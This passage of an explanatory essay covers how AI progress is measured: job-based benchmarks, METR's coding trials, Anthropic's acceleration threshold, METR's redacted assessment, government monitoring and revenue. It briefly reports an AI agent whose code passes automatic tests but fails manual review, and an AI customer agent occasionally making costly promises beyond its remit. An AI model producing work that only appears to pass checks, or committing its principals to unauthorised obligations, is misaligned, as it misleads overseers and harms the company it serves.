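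An employer also has to consider rare failures. Suppose a human agent mishandles 5% of calls at a cost of $20 each, or $1 per call on average. An AI system mishandles only 3%, which costs 60 cents per call, but once in a thousand calls it makes a promise that costs the company $5,000. That adds $5 per call, so the AI's errors cost more than five times as much as the human's, despite its better success rate. Brundage makes this argument against using universal intelligence for economic questions, and also objects that it rewards success in environments no customer will ever pay for.

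### Measuring AI by the work it can do

Two benchmarks from the autumn of 2025 took actual jobs as their starting point and gave wildly different impressions.

OpenAI released GDPval in September. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, and each requires a product such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation compare the AI's version with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December and 83% for GPT-5.4 the following March.

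The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index in October. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in areas such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at launch met that standard on six projects, or 2.5%.

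So within about a month, one group could report that AI had nearly matched professionals and another that it could do almost none of their work. Part of the difference comes from the tasks they sampled. A GDPval task takes an expert about seven hours on average, while a freelance project took about 29. Many of the freelance projects also required video or three-dimensional models, which language models handled badly. GDPval supplies the relevant files and full instructions, and leaves out the conversations in which a client and a worker figure out what the client wants.

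The scoring matters as well. A grader who prefers one of two reports needn't think that either is good enough to use, whereas a client has to accept or reject the whole project. Imagine a project with ten parts, all of which must be right, and suppose that success on one part doesn't affect the others:

| Chance of getting each part right | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting the whole project right | 11% | 35% | 60% |

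The share of acceptable projects would rise by 24 points and then 25, while a benchmark that scores parts would show gains of 10 points and then 5 over the same period, and people might conclude from the benchmark that progress was slowing. A low score on complete projects is therefore compatible with fast progress on benchmarks, and is a poor reason to expect the score to stay low.

### Measuring what AI does for people at work

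Both benchmarks compare an AI system with a person. To measure how much AI helps a person, researchers have to watch people work with and without it.

METR ran a randomised trial of AI coding tools in early 2025. According to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with it.

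These developers knew their projects unusually well, which left an assistant less to contribute, and the projects had high standards. METR (2025) also had an AI agent attempt a few of the same tasks alone. The agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review. Many of those attempts would have counted as successes on a benchmark scored by tests, even though the developers would have had to work on the code more before using it.

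METR distrusted its later uplift figures of 1.04 to 1.2 because some programmers were unwilling to work without AI. This kind of selection can easily distort a trial's results. Suppose all tasks are equally long, and AI halves the time for a quarter of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 12.5%. If developers keep half of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the study, to avoid the risk of doing them without AI, the measured saving drops to about 7%. As AI improves, people will hold back more tasks, so a series of such trials could understate the growth in uplift.

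Companies' own figures are far larger. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports the company's count of code per engineer, and The Indian Express reports what METR heard from Anthropic's staff:

| What is measured at Anthropic | Increase |
|---|---|
| Code per engineer per day, third quarter of 2026 against 2024 | 45-fold |
| Staff's own estimate of their productivity with the best internal model, against no AI | about 12-fold |
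| Pace of improvement in models on well-specified tasks, against March 2024 to October 2025 | about 2-fold |

All three could be accurate. People write more code when coding takes less effort, including code they would once have considered not worth the trouble. In a July note, METR (2026) examined an eightfold rise in researchers' code output. Counting lines of code can't show how much faster coding became, because that depends on how easily code can replace other work. If the two can hardly replace each other, researchers move their time to the other work, and an eightfold rise means that coding has become at least 23 times as fast while people spend about a third as long on it. Their overall productivity then rises only 2.75-fold. If code can easily replace other work, researchers spend nearly twice as long coding, and a 4.2-fold gain in speed is enough to explain the same output.

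More of the speedup is lost between individuals and the whole company. If AI makes people 12 times as fast at 80% of the work and no faster at the rest, the whole job goes 3.75 times as fast. Research also has to wait for experiments to finish, as the feedback models assume. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the 12-fold figure as very weak evidence, partly because it came from quick polls on the messaging service Slack. That caution seems right, since developers in an earlier trial misjudged even the direction of the effect. But the staff's estimates had doubled within a few months, which a constant tendency to exaggerate wouldn't explain.

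### A safety threshold defined by a rate

A developer's safety policy can tie precautions to a level of capability or to a rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does both for automated research. Anthropic meets the threshold if it has a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace at which its models improve, so that they make two years' progress in one.

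The rate is worth watching because danger may arise before full automation. In May 2026 METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for missing this possibility, and for relying on a small staff survey whose results were of little use in judging the overall risk. If progress has doubled in speed and is still speeding up, a company has less time to test each generation of models, even if people still make every important decision.

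The rule requires Anthropic to compare the current pace of progress with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without that help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so a company that only hired twice as many people wouldn't qualify. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant doubled progress in capabilities, because readers could have taken the earlier wording to mean doubled researcher productivity. Anthropic's staff estimate that their productivity passed that threshold long ago.

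Using the fastest earlier pace as the baseline matters a great deal. Epoch AI's public index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. A developer gaining 28 points a year would be moving 3.5 times as fast as in the earlier period but 1.9 times as fast as in the later one, so it would pass a threshold of two only against the earlier period. A rule like this also needs a scale on which equal steps mean equal progress, and Lewis doubts that any measure of AI capability has one.

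### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders can't apply such a rule using published scores. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up its own development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. METR's November assessment is the most thorough attempt to collect such evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews.

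METR saw Anthropic's benchmark scores for unreleased models and sample tasks, records of computing power and staff numbers, and estimates of how efficient the company's algorithms had become. METR's list, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also includes surveys by team, spending on AI agents, and documents about research AI had done by itself. Two Anthropic researchers met METR frequently and prepared data for it. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive.

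The main published evidence for METR's estimate that the pace has doubled is that scores on Anthropic's capability index were growing 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny. Adding models from all other developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's older models were better than their recorded scores, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

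The unreleased models matter a lot here. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could still have argued that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace was the same before and after it. The estimate in the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card, which excluded the newest internal models, was 1.7.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the current speed-up to AI, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. The measured improvement may also be larger than the real one. Infobae reports that METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. The index could therefore rise quickly while AI improves slowly at the sort of work that GDPval's graders and freelancers' clients judge.

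Readers can check only part of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and the company could remove anything that wasn't public. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of what might slow the company down, and forecasts for future models. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and did so in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

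Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reprinted. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that showing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster and so worsen the risks that worry METR. This is a serious argument for redacting technical details, but it applies less obviously to summary numbers, such as how much faster a particular stage of training has become. Those numbers would have helped readers judge whether AI or a late start in reinforcement learning explains the acceleration.

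METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work. According to Bot Mutiny, METR disclosed that Anthropic dropped a planned check before METR had reached a conclusion. The check concerned how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. None of this suggests that the estimate is wrong, but an evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill is in a weaker position than an auditor with a legal right to inspect the company's records.

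### Meeting the threshold by expectation

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

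These measurements are too rough for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter in practice. Even in November, the interval around the benchmark estimate ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the data were about as consistent with a company well below the threshold as with one well above it.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock-market launch that it had met the threshold. The company cited its general pace of improvement and its expectations for later models, not evidence from the models it already had. The policy allows this because the rule applies when the company will "observe or expect" the doubling. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't appear to meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

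The case for counting expectations is that scores show an acceleration late. Suppose a developer's pace doubles from 15 index points a year to 30. After three months, its best model is less than 4 points above the old trend, hardly more than the usual error in one model's score. After six months, the gap is 7.5 points and fairly clear, but the company has already made a year's worth of progress at the old rate. Anthropic admitted in a version of the filing from 2 November that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

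But an expectation is much harder to check than a score. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR could not publish the forecasts it saw. A company could just as freely decide that it expects nothing alarming. The rule would be more useful if developers had to record their forecasts and let an evaluator publish the errors later, as hindcasting does for older technologies.

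The threshold also commits Anthropic to less than its name might suggest. Zinner describes plans to record critical development work and use AI to search the records for threats, do ambitious security research, and systematically assess the models' alignment. In the policy, Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them alone.

### Public monitoring by governments

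Governments have to regulate companies that know far more about AI than they do. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at Anthropic, proposed that governments build their own capacity to track AI, as they track inflation or road traffic. They define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring as repeating those measurements over time. Monitoring would let officials notice changes without first convening experts.

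Whittlestone and Clark proposed measuring both AI systems already in use and research that may matter later. Their example of a system in use was facial recognition. In 2018 a project called Gender Shades found that commercial systems worked less well for some genders and skin types. The American standards agency NIST tested more than a hundred systems in 2019 and found large differences in performance between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted such tests to run continuously, which would also push companies to fix problems before the next results came out. For research, they suggested counting publications, following benchmarks, and tracking who controls the talent, data and computing power. Comparing trends could show, for example, that AI for attacking computer systems was improving faster than AI for defending them.

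The paper recommended starting with small pilots, such as contests to find weaknesses in vision systems or a national record of harm caused by AI. It said governments could pay outsiders to do some of the work but should set the aims and keep the core data themselves. Otherwise, it predicted, the gap between what companies and officials know would keep growing, surprises would lead to hurried laws, and private interests would fund measurement that suited them.

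Since then, governments have built part of this. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and the United States created a counterpart within NIST. The British institute tests leading models, maintains the Inspect software that METR uses, and in December 2025 published a *Frontier AI Trends Report* based on its own results. The European Union has an AI Office to oversee its rules for general-purpose models. METR works with the British institute, belongs to a NIST consortium and gives the European office technical help. METR (2025) planned for governments to use its research directly in tracking risk.

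Organizations outside government still do much of the regular measurement. In Costa's audit, METR alone supplied more than half of the results, and Epoch AI maintains the best-known public index. The prediction about private measurement has therefore partly come true. Neither organization seems to serve narrow commercial interests, since METR is funded by donations and Epoch AI publishes its methods, but companies decide what METR may see.

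The 2021 proposal wouldn't have solved that problem, because Whittlestone and Clark explicitly limited governments to what an ordinary customer could obtain. That was reasonable when the main worries were biased face recognition and doctored videos, which officials could study in products on sale. But customer access wouldn't reveal a speed-up that appears first in unreleased models. Mowshowitz backs a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report. A standing duty to give a public body the main figures in confidence would be less dramatic than a subpoena, and it would produce a series of figures over time. Anthropic has committed to hosting outside evaluators inside the company, but that arrangement is voluntary, so it doesn't guarantee that officials will continue to receive the figures.

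### Economic measures and their delay

Someone who has to track AI with a single number might reasonably choose an economic one such as revenue, which has a unit everybody understands. Developers can't raise it by training on leaked test questions, and it reflects the messy work that benchmarks leave out, because customers stop paying for tools that don't help them. Todd adds that competition from free models tends to push prices below what AI is worth to its users, so revenue is more likely to understate AI's value than to exaggerate it.

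The usual objection to economic measures is that they lag. Companies need time to test a new model, rewrite their procedures and train their staff. If that takes a year while the time horizon doubles every four months, today's economic results reflect models whose horizon was an eighth as long as the current one. A constant delay matters little when the trend is steady, because it shifts the curve without changing its slope. It matters more when the pace changes, because the economic data show the change a year late.

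Revenue from selling AI lags AI progress much less than output or employment in the wider economy does. Anthropic's revenue was $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about thirteen times as much as a year earlier, according to Mint, while the Stanford panel still found no effect of AI in national statistics. A bigger problem than the lag is that revenue also changes for reasons unrelated to capability. If a developer cuts prices by 90% and customers use five times as much, revenue halves even though people get far more from AI.

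Adding companies' revenues together can also create a trend that no single company shows. Todd reports that revenue at the leading developers grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026, though OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company starts with 90% of the market and grows 3.5-fold every year, and the other starts with 10% and grows tenfold. Total revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

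Revenue also includes money from harmful uses. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including rival developers who trained on its models' answers. And a model that a company keeps for its own research earns nothing directly, however much it speeds up development of the next one.

Economic measures seem the least bad summary for questions about work, especially when combined with trials that compare people with and without AI. A finance ministry estimating next year's tax receipts can accept a year's delay in these measures, because the same delay affects the receipts. An official who wants to know whether AI research is speeding up can't wait that long, and would learn more from the scores of unreleased models, even on an imperfect index.
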